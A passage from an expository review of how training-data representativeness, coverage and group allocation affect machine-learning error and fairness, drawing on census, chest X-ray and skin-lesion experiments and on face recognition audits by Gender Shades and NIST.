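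The 50/50 sample still gives the correct overall repayment rate of 60%, because both groups repay at the same rate. Ochsner therefore argues that representativeness is a property of a particular estimate, not of a dataset as a whole. The lender can correct the average income by counting each person from A 1.8 times and each person from B 0.2 times. Large health surveys similarly recruit extra people from minorities and then weight the answers to match the population's proportions.

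The conflict is greatest when the total is fixed and small. If the lender could check all 10,000 records, it would have 1,000 people from B while keeping the applicants' proportions. Neither entropy nor the Hill number reflects this improvement, so a developer who cares about coverage should also report the number of people in each group. None of these measures identifies the split that minimises a model's errors, which may be neither of the two.

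### Experiments on US census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the two aims on census data from 2018. They trained linear regression models to predict income from about ten facts, such as age, education, race and hours worked. The full training set had 156,532 Californians, and each smaller sample had a fifth as many.

For reflection, they divided people into 54 cells by age, sex and race and drew from each cell in proportion to its size. For coverage, they used one method that was more likely to pick people who had few similar neighbours in the data, and another that favoured sets of people with high geometric diversity. They then tested every model on other Californians.

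| Training data | Average squared error | Disparity in predictions | Effective number of racial groups (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.791 | 0.229 | Not reported |
| Reflection sample | 0.792 | 0.240 | 3.3 |
| Coverage, few neighbours | 0.832 | 0.164 | 6.2 |
| Coverage, geometric | 0.799 | 0.214 | 7.0 |

The disparity column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the incomes that a model predicted for white people (62.2% of the data) and for Native American people (0.9%). The few-neighbours sample reduced this disparity by about a third compared with the reflection sample, but raised the error by 5%. A second measure, which compares people with similar actual incomes, also fell, from 0.0017 to 0.0010. Neither measure is an error rate for Native Americans, so the results don't show how much more accurate the predictions for them became.

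The ranking changed when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The few-neighbours model beat the reflection model in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. When the task was only to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, it did better in 43. The pattern was the same when they trained on Massachusetts. A sample that mirrors California is a good guide to California, but it includes few of the people who are rare there and may be common elsewhere.

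These results are for simple linear models, which fit everyone with one set of weights, so a change in proportions affects them a lot. A more flexible model might have lost less accuracy in California. The experiment also shows a weakness in the Wasserstein distance, which was 1.3 for race in the few-neighbours sample. That is possible only if some racial categories count as more than one unit apart. The distance was presumably calculated from the census's numeric codes for race, so its size means very little.

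### Combinations of attributes

A dataset can match the population on each attribute separately and still miss whole groups of people. Suppose half of the lender's applicants in each group are women, and the lender picks 1,000 records that include 100 people from B and 500 women. Both proportions are right even if all 100 people from B are men.

One remedy is to match every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added attribute. Ochsner repeats an example from 1977 in which eight ordinary variables produce 57,600 combinations. The table below applies this example to the lender's 10,000 records, of which 1,000 come from B. The last column assumes that each person is equally likely to fall into any combination. Real people cluster, which would leave even more combinations empty.

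| Attributes, added one at a time | Combinations | Records per combination | Records from B per combination | Combinations with nobody from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 categories) | 2 | 5,000 | 500 | 0% |
| Marital status (4) | 8 | 1,250 | 125 | 0% |
| Family size (5) | 40 | 250 | 25 | 0% |
| Region (4) | 160 | 63 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Type of city (6) | 960 | 10 | 1 | 35% |
| Occupation (5) | 4,800 | 2 | 0.2 | 81% |
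| Education (4) | 19,200 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Income (3) | 57,600 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 98% |

With five attributes, a third of the combinations have nobody from B, although the lender has a thousand people from that group. ImageNet's creators had the same problem when they tried to balance its pictures of people. They could balance only one attribute at a time, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few pictures.

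A sample that matches a population on some attributes may also match it on others that are correlated with them. Chasalow and Levy give the example of estimating the average length of people's right arms by choosing people whose left arms are of average length. Most correlations are much weaker than that. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) describes an algorithm that chose 500 of 10,000 people to match a population on sex, general health, and the combinations of state and age and of education and income. The chosen sample was closer to the population's distribution of body weight than random draws that used carefully calculated weights, but further from its distribution of height. Both methods did far better than picking 500 people with equal probability.

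An empty combination does not always harm a model. If being older, being a woman and being from B each affect repayment separately, a model can learn the three effects from different people and add them up for an older woman from B. Its predictions for her will be wrong if the combination has an effect of its own, for example because older women in B often have no credit history in their own name. The lender can't check which is true without some older women from B in its test data, so it has to decide in advance which combinations are likely to matter and collect data on enough people in each. That requires knowledge about the applicants that isn't in the table.

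### Claims of diversity in published datasets

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also surveyed how researchers use these ideas in 108 papers that introduced datasets in a track at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and 32 papers from ICCV 2021, a computer vision conference. Descriptions of the sampling method were most common, followed by coverage, which appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers. The idea of a miniature appeared in 14% and 31%, respectively. (A paper could use several ideas.) Engineers who work with data also seem to think in terms of coverage. The 16 practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) judged representativeness by how well the data covered the situations in which a system must behave safely.

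About 9% of the NeurIPS papers and 6% of the ICCV papers claimed that their data were representative without supporting the claim. One of them described a sample of Wikipedia passages as representative of all possible time-sensitive information. Other papers were more open about the limits of their data. One noted that two thirds of its dataset of European church buildings came from four countries, probably because those countries have large and active Wikipedia communities.

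Saying that a dataset has broad coverage is easier than measuring its coverage. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% of the accompanying papers explained why the data needed to be diverse, and about three quarters did not discuss the limits of their collection method. Of 21 datasets captured in real-world settings, 13 lacked information about where and when the data were captured or who collected them.

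"Diverse" also had different meanings. Four of the datasets supposedly covered diverse weather, but one sorted weather into nine categories and another into three. Some creators treated size as a substitute for variety. One paper argued that its collection of crowd photographs was more diverse because it had so many images. Zhao and colleagues reply that a larger dataset isn't automatically more varied, and the lender's records support this. Adding ten times as many applicants from the same branches would add very few people from groups that rarely visit those branches.

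They recommend borrowing from the social sciences, where researchers define an abstract quality, choose observable indicators for it and then test whether the indicators work. They apply this to Segment Anything, a dataset of 11 million images that Meta released in 2023. Meta defined geographic diversity by country and national income level, which is much clearer than most definitions. However, it used a language tool to infer each image's country from the caption, and such a tool can confuse the country Georgia with the US state. Counting by country also hides differences within each country, so pictures of a few wealthy districts would count the same as pictures from all over the country.

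In 48.5% of cases, the evidence for a dataset included how well a model performed on it. Zhao and colleagues object that performance can improve for reasons unrelated to diversity, such as a shortcut, an accidental pattern that predicts the label. Diversity scores are not obviously a better guide to whether the data will be useful. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) computed several such scores for chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on five versions of the training data: all the images, only those of women, only those of men, and only those from each of two scanners.

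Scores for coverage, which measured only the variety of the images or patient records, had little relation to a model's accuracy. A score for reflection, which compared the training images with the test images, predicted accuracy better, as one would expect when both come from the same hospital. Five training sets are too few to be conclusive, and they also differed in how many sick patients they contained. The model trained only on men even did slightly better than the one trained on everybody (an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.80), although it had half as many training images.

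Sourget and colleagues also interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in X-rays. But a model trained on images from two scanners was worse at recognising pneumothorax in the three test patients imaged on the second scanner than a model trained without that scanner's images. This is probably because the two scanners contributed almost equal numbers of training images, but 270 of the first scanner's images showed a pneumothorax and only 36 of the second's did. A model could therefore treat the look of the second scanner's images as a sign of health. Three patients are few, but images of healthy people showed a similar split between the scanners. The training set had plenty of images from each scanner and about 300 cases of the disease, but few cases from the second scanner.

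## How a group's share of the data affects its error rate

The X-ray training sets in the last example differed in more than their mix of patients, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of allocation, the fraction of the training set that comes from a given group. Other researchers have isolated it by keeping the size of the training set fixed and changing only its mix. Their results range from large effects to none.

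A shortage of data on some groups has done harm in practice. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, give the example of the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 and produced a widely used risk score for heart disease. The study's original participants were nearly all white, and the score's predictions were inaccurate for other groups. When researchers recalculated the weights of the same risk factors from more diverse data, the predictions became about equally good across racial groups.

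### Two ways that scarcity raises error

Suppose the lender wants to predict incomes, which average 40 in A and 30 in B, and uses a crude model that predicts the same number for everyone. Training minimises the average squared error over all records, and A supplies nine tenths of them, so the model predicts 39. That is 1 too low for the average person in A and 9 too high for the average person in B. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change the prediction. With equal numbers of records from each group, the model would predict 35, which would reduce the error for the average person in B from 9 to 5 but raise it for the average person in A from 1 to 5.

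A better model could have a separate starting level for each group. The majority would then no longer pull B's predictions upward, but the model would need people from B to learn B's level. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work out the expected squared error for a model of this kind, in which the groups differ only in their starting level and share the effects of all other features. If v is the variance of the part of the outcome that no feature explains, and n_g is the number of training examples from the group, the error is about:

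v × (1 + 1/n_g)

plus a small amount that depends on the total number of examples. With 10 people from B, the 1/n_g adds 10% to the unavoidable error. With 1,000 it adds 0.1%. People from A still help B here, because they help the model learn the shared effects.

The crude model makes errors on group B because B is a small share of the data, while the better model does so because the data include too few people from B. Most real models have both problems to some degree. Training a separate model for each group stops the majority from skewing the minority's predictions, but it also prevents each model from learning patterns the groups share. In preliminary tests reported in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), training separate models increased errors in both groups.

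### Which part of a gap more data can close

Chen and colleagues divide a group's error into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. If two applicants have identical records and only one repays, no model can get both right. The remedy is to measure something new about them.
- Misfit is the difference between the best possible prediction and the one that the model would typically make, over many training sets. The figure of 39 for everyone is an example. The remedy is a more flexible model. (Chen and colleagues call this part "bias", in the statistician's sense, which has nothing to do with prejudice.)
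- Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of one particular training set. The remedy is more examples.

If N, M and V stand for these parts, the gap between the groups is:

|(N_A − N_B) + (M_A − M_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

The differences can cancel out, so a small gap doesn't mean all three are small. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the groups differ in noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets new information or performs worse than it could. More examples of the same kind will not reduce the part of the gap that comes from noise.

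The parts are hard to measure separately because noise and misfit are both defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. Chen and colleagues estimate the combined size of noise and misfit by training on increasingly large samples, fitting a curve to each group's error and extending it to an unlimited amount of data. The remaining error is noise or misfit. They warn that the curve's end point is difficult to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

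Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training set size on the Adult income data, which cover 32,561 people, a third of them women. The model had to identify people who earned more than $50,000. It missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, but this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggest that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Much of the gap was among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer job categories might help. Although women were the smaller group, the model made fewer errors overall on them than on men, probably because so few women were high earners.

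Chen and colleagues used a set of 13,244 book reviews to test how well models could predict a rating from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error for those was 0.358, compared with 0.224 for books by men. A larger training set with the same mix lowered both errors but didn't close the gap. The researchers then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. This second test used a simpler type of model, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

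A model that predicted hospital deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients showed a third pattern. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only about 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The lower figure is uncertain because the dataset has only 832 Hispanic patients, and far fewer with cancer. Extra training data did not seem to help for patients with cancer, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding laboratory results or a fuller patient history.

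### A formula for a group's error

Rolf and colleagues propose a general formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training set:

error of group g ≈ s² n_g^(−p) + t² n^(−q) + d

- s² n_g^(−p) is the part that only data from the group itself can reduce. n_g is the number of examples from the group, s sets the size of this part, and p sets how quickly it shrinks.
- t² n^(−q) is the part that data from anyone can reduce. n is the total number of examples, and t and q play the same roles as s and p.
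- d is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which Chen and colleagues would divide into noise and misfit.

The values of s, t and d can differ between groups. If the lender trained a separate model for each group, t would be zero, because A's records could not affect B's predictions. If group membership made no difference to repayment, and the model reflected this, s would be zero.

The effect of adding examples from B depends heavily on the exponent p. When p is 1, doubling the number of examples from B halves the group-specific part of B's error. When p is 0.2, doubling reduces that part by only 13%, and halving it takes 32 times as many examples.

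The formula also gives the split that minimises the overall error. Suppose the lender can afford n records and chooses the fraction a_g that comes from each group. The overall error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by their shares of the population, w_g. Since n is fixed, the choice of split affects only the group-specific parts, so the lender has to minimise:

Σ w_g s_g² (a_g n)^(−p)

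At the best split, the lender can't gain by swapping a record from one group for a record from another. The benefit of slightly more data must therefore be the same for every group, which means that

p w_g s_g² n^(−p) a_g^(−(p+1))

has the same value for all of them. Solving for a_g gives:

a_g is proportional to (w_g s_g²)^(1/(p+1))

For the lender, w is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Assume s is the same for both. If p is 1, the exponent is one half, and A should have √(0.9/0.1) = 3 times as many records as B. B then makes up 25% of the data but only 10% of the applicants. If p is 0.2, A should have 9^(1/1.2) = 6.2 times as many, and B makes up about 14% of the data.

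The table compares these splits with a proportional one and an equal one. The errors are only the group-specific parts, in units of s²/n^p.

| p | B's share of the data | Error for B | Error for A | Average over applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.00 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 25% (lowest average) | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.58 | 1.02 | 1.078 |
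| 0.2 | 14% (lowest average) | 1.49 | 1.03 | 1.076 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.149 |

Whether a small allocation for minorities is best for overall accuracy, as people sometimes argue, depends on p. If p is 1, a proportional sample does no better on average than an equal one, and a sample with 25% from B beats both. This may be why face analysis companies that collected more data on the groups with the most errors often improved their overall accuracy too, as Rolf and colleagues note. If p is 0.2, a proportional split has almost the same average error as the best split. Compared with the proportional split, an equal split then cuts B's error by 27% but raises the average by about 7%, and the lender has to judge whether that is worth it, since the formula doesn't settle the question.

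A group whose error depends more on its own data should get a larger share of the training data. If p is 1 and s² is four times as large for B as for A, B's best share rises from 25% to 40%.

### Five datasets and a pilot sample

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, with two groups in each. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%. They then added runs with training sets of different sizes and fitted the formula, letting the exponents differ between groups.

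| Dataset | Groups | Prediction | Fitted p for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4, photographs | Animals; vehicles | Moves by air or by land | 0.47; 0.54 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | Patients 55 and over; under 55 | Malignant or benign | 0.20; 0.13 |
| Goodreads, book reviews | History; fantasy | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.07; 0.02 |
| Mooc, online courses | At most secondary education; more | Earned a certificate | 0.14; 0.07 |
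| Adult, census records | Women; men | Income above $50,000 | 0.02; 0.21 |

Overall error changed little across a wide range of splits and rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when fewer than 10% of the photographs showed animals or fewer than 20% of the skin images came from older patients. Each group's error could change considerably over the same range, so a developer can often reduce error for the worse-off group while barely raising overall error. Weighting a scarce group's examples more heavily helped most when the group was almost absent, but it helped less than a well-chosen training set did.

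The fitted values differ greatly between datasets. For animals, the group-specific part of the error falls from about 0.19 with 500 images to 0.07 with 5,000. For women in the Adult data, it falls by less than 0.001 between 100 and 10,000 records. Data on men improved the model's predictions for women almost as much as data on women did.

All the exponents are well below 1, which would put the best split fairly close to the population's proportions. But the derivation assumes p is the same for both groups, and in the Adult data one fitted value is about ten times the other. Quite different sets of fitted values can also match the same results about equally well, and Rolf and colleagues caution against taking any of them literally.

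In a pilot experiment, Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews from each Goodreads genre, fitted the formula, and used it to choose the split for a new sample that would minimise the error of the worse-off genre. They repeated this ten times. On average, the worse-off genre did better with the chosen splits than with a proportional or an equal one, and overall error was no higher. But the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new sample of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. A lender that used a single pilot study to plan a much larger collection could therefore get almost any recommended split.

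The formula also doesn't allow for cases where more data makes a model worse. In the skin lesion data, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study, SONIC, in which every lesion was benign. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out, the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. The formula doesn't account for wrong labels either. If loan officers marked good payers in B as bad, a model trained on more records from B would learn that pattern more reliably. Ceccon and colleagues have compared the effects of absent groups and biased labels.

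### Chest X-rays and deepfakes

Chest X-rays provide some of the best evidence that a group's share of the training data can by itself affect its error rate. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise 14 conditions from 48,568 images and varied the share of female patients in steps of 25 percentage points. They kept the number of cases of each disease equal between male and female images, so only the sex ratio changed. When one sex made up a quarter of the training data, the model did significantly worse on that sex than a model trained on equal numbers of both.

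Balanced training also did about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. Replacing half of the women's images with men's did not measurably worsen results for women. This looks more like a minimum that each group needs to reach than a steady benefit from each extra image.

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, however, found that the share of women in the training data often didn't explain which sex the model diagnosed better. Some patients in the collection had up to 184 images, so a few people could have a large influence on the model. The study used one image per patient and trained on 0%, 50% or 100% women. The mix still mattered, strongly for some diseases, but for pneumothorax the model was better at diagnosing men even when it had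 trained only on women. In a second collection, CheXpert, it was better at diagnosing pneumothorax in women whatever the mix.

Weng and colleagues tested whether breast tissue obscuring the lungs explained the gap by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, regardless of the training collection. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in the NIH images or their labels, and changing the training mix cannot correct a fault in the test set.

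*FairTalking-Bench* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from balanced data for detectors of deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of people. It compared two training sets, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos and the same mix of programs used to make the fakes. One set was demographically balanced, while the other was 65% male and had more than three times as many white people as Black people. Detectors trained on the balanced set were more accurate and had smaller disparities between groups. Since sex, race and age changed together, the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

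### When a larger share does not help

Borza and colleagues were more pessimistic. Using six datasets, including loans, law school results and intensive care records, they found that more representative data rarely produced fairer classifiers. They define representativeness as closeness to a target mix of groups. The target can be the population's own mix, but in their tests of sampling methods it was half from each group. Their finding is therefore not only that proportional samples serve minorities poorly.

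On the intensive care data, they drew samples of 2,000 patients with every possible mix of groups and measured the AUC for each group. A larger share usually helped a group slightly or made no difference. One mix gave both age groups the same AUC, but for ethnicity and gender, the same group had the higher AUC in every mix. On the Adult data, the mix mattered only when a group's share was near 0% or 100%, which agrees with the tiny effect that Rolf and colleagues found for women.

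Borza and colleagues blame differences in how hard the groups are to learn. In a simplified case with a single feature, they derive the expected difference in error between two groups:

√(2/π) × (σ_0/√n_0 − σ_1/√n_1)

Here n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of examples, and σ_0 and σ_1 measure how noisy the groups' labels are. The difference is zero when n_0 = (σ_0²/σ_1²) n_1. If B's labels were twice as noisy as A's, the lender would need four times as many records from B as from A, so B would supply 80% of the data. Even if the labels were equally noisy, the lender would need equal numbers from each group, which gives B a much larger share than the split that minimises total error. The formula is incomplete because it gives a gap of zero with unlimited data, however much the noise differs. Chen and colleagues proved that a difference in noise leaves a gap that more data cannot remove.

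A more complex model did help on the Adult data. Borza and colleagues used models that combine many small decision trees. Making the trees deeper and more numerous generally narrowed the gaps in AUC and in true positive and true negative rates, whatever the mix, and mostly improved accuracy as well. This would be expected if part of the gap is due to misfit.

Developers can rarely pick individuals from a pool, as these experiments do. They usually have to add a whole source, such as another hospital, whose patients differ in more than their demographics. When Borza and colleagues changed the mix by choosing hospitals, raising the share of one ethnic group or gender beyond its share of the test data made the model worse for everyone. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used data from 12 American hospitals, starting with 1,000 patients from one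 and adding 1,000 from another. Across these combinations, the change in an ethnic group's share had no significant relationship with the change in accuracy for that group. At one hospital, extra data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

The result also depends on how a developer defines the groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), resampling the training data to balance the groups helped the worst-off group under some definitions and lowered its accuracy under others.

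### How far apart a model places the groups

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for these mixed results. Many developers now start with a pre-trained model, which has already learned from other data, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. The model converts each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses that list to make the prediction. If the lists for two groups look alike among people with the same label, examples from either group should have much the same effect on the last layer, but if the lists are far apart, the model needs examples from both groups.

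To test this, Alloula and colleagues used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They trained a starting model on a random part of each dataset. For each pair of groups, they then fine-tuned it on eleven training sets of the same size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and repeated this nine times. They measured sensitivity as the slope of a straight line fitted to the group's accuracy at each share. A slope of 0.1 means that a group's accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning data come from that group than when none do.

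Slopes on the real datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of their averages for balanced accuracy, first with the whole model fine-tuned and then with only the last layer.

| Dataset and grouping | Whole model | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin lesions, by sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Comments, by mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
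| Chest X-rays, by frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays, by race | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Skin lesions, split at random | −0.010 | −0.001 |

A random split should have no effect, so its slope of −0.010 roughly indicates how noisy the skin lesion results are. In the chest X-ray experiments, the starting model had already been trained on a random sample of all patients, so the near-zero slopes for sex and race don't mean that a model could perform adequately without any training data from women or Black patients. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were much larger than with last-layer fine-tuning.

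The data did not consistently support three more familiar explanations: that a group benefits more if it was rare in the original training data, if the starting model did badly on it, or if its labels were very uneven. In the comment data, sensitivity was strongly correlated with both the starting model's accuracy and the unevenness of the labels, but in the skin lesion data it was not strongly correlated with any of the three factors. Alloula and colleagues also tried the formula from Rolf and colleagues, but the fits were again unstable. For one sex in the chest X-rays, the estimate of t was 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746.

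Their own measure is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. For a single number in the list, it is:

TV = ½ Σ |share of group 0 in bin b − share of group 1 in bin b|

where the sum is over narrow ranges, or bins, of that number. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Alloula and colleagues calculate it separately for people with each label and average it over all the numbers in the list.

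The digit dataset is the simplest example. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones in images that were red or green, so a model had to identify the digit but could ignore the colour. As expected, digits below and above five were about twice as far apart as red and green ones. Accuracy fell sharply for digits missing from the fine-tuning data, but hardly changed for missing colours. In the other three datasets, greater distance also went with greater sensitivity, whether Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer or trained the whole model.

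They also prove a limit on sensitivity. Take two models that share a fixed representation and differ only in a last layer trained on different mixes. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group:

|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

The last layer receives almost the same inputs for both groups, so any rule it learns must treat them almost alike. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.01, neither group's accuracy can change by more than 0.11.

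The theorem is narrower than the hypothesis. It holds only while the representation stays fixed, as in last-layer fine-tuning, where the accuracy slopes reached only about 0.02. The large slopes come from training the whole model, which the theorem doesn't cover, although Alloula and colleagues found that the distances changed little during that training. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't prove that the mix will matter. It requires the distance between whole representations, and an average over single numbers can miss differences in how those numbers combine. In the small skin lesion dataset, even random splits had a measured distance above 0.25, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

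In a further experiment, Alloula and colleagues tested whether distance between groups' representations causes sensitivity. They added a penalty that pushed the representations together during the first stage of training on chest X-rays. The distance fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79% to 74%, so the model may have become less sensitive partly because it had learned less.

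The method may still help in deciding where to spend money. With two large pre-trained radiology models, the distances were greatest for imaging features, such as the view or scanner type, and smaller for age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Alloula and colleagues don't offer a way to calculate the best mix, and they warn that their groups were coarse. A model that is insensitive to the share of white and non-white patients could still depend on the share of a particular ethnic group among the non-white patients.

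## Disparities measured in face recognition, speech recognition and medicine

Researchers who train their own models can change the mix of people in the data and measure the effect. Auditors of commercial systems rarely can, because companies seldom disclose their training data. An audit can show that a system fails more often for one group, but the cause might be the training data, the camera, a threshold the operator chose, or the audit's test images.

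### Gender Shades and the re-audit

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Because light-skinned people dominated the existing test sets, Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by skin type and sex. All three programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

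In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, publishing the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

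Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the parliament has both light-skinned and dark-skinned members, to check whether poor photographs of African politicians could have produced the original gap. They found the same pattern.

The re-audit does not prove that better training data fixed the problem, although it is often taken as proof. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data, but it had also improved the classifier, so nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. The companies also knew which test they had failed and could have targeted it. Later audits can't track these products much further, because IBM left the market for general-purpose face analysis in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender tool.

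### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition checks whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two faces are. It treats the pair as a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person fall short of it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

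Which face recognition error is worse depends on how the system is used. In Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that someone whose phone fails to recognise them can usually try again. A false match in a database search can put the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

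Searches also multiply small error rates. If a photograph of someone who isn't in a database goes through N comparisons, and each has the same independent chance of a false match (the false match rate, or FMR), the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or about N × FMR when the result is small

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and women never match men. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then has an 18% chance of a false alarm, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database has fewer women. This calculation doesn't apply to some algorithms, because they adjust their scores to keep false alarms roughly constant as the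 database grows.

False matches in face recognition have harmed people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage wasn't pregnant. Staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Federal regulators later barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, and noted more false matches in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

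### Results from NIST

NIST tests algorithms that developers send it, using large collections of photographs that the developers never see. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), its first big study of demographic differences, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Most performed differently for different groups. False matches were generally more common among women, East Asians, Africans, and the very young and old.

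That pattern has lasted. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed results for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. NIST compared high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, using the same threshold for everyone. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 and under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps persisted in the September 2026 results, although the most accurate algorithms had changed.

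NIST also measures false alarms in searches of a database of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the database produce a false alarm. With one algorithm it highlights, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. With another, the rate for West African women is 19 times as high. With the most even algorithm it highlights, no group's rate is more than three times the rate for East European women.

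Part of these ratios comes from the test database. It has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and a group with more people in the database has more chances of a false match. Dividing each false alarm rate by the number of people from that group gives a rough correction. The ratio for East Asian women then falls from 200 to about 60, but the ratio for West African women rises from 19 to about 50. So the make-up of the database exaggerated one gap and hid most of the other. (The correction assumes that nearly all false matches occur within a group, which is close to what NIST found.)

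The portraits were good, so poor image quality can't be the main explanation for these false matches. Image quality can still matter outside such tests. Grother shows that very low-resolution images of different people can get high similarity scores, and lists low resolution alongside demographic effects as a cause of false alarms in live video.

Cameras matter more for false non-matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of poor lighting, which can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and unadjusted cameras, which photograph very tall or short people at an angle. Groups differ much less in false non-matches than in false matches.

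NIST blames differences in false match rates on developers who neither use diverse training data nor train their algorithms to equalise those rates. This is plausible, but NIST's tests can't confirm it because NIST receives the finished algorithms without their training data.

### The algorithm used on the UK police database

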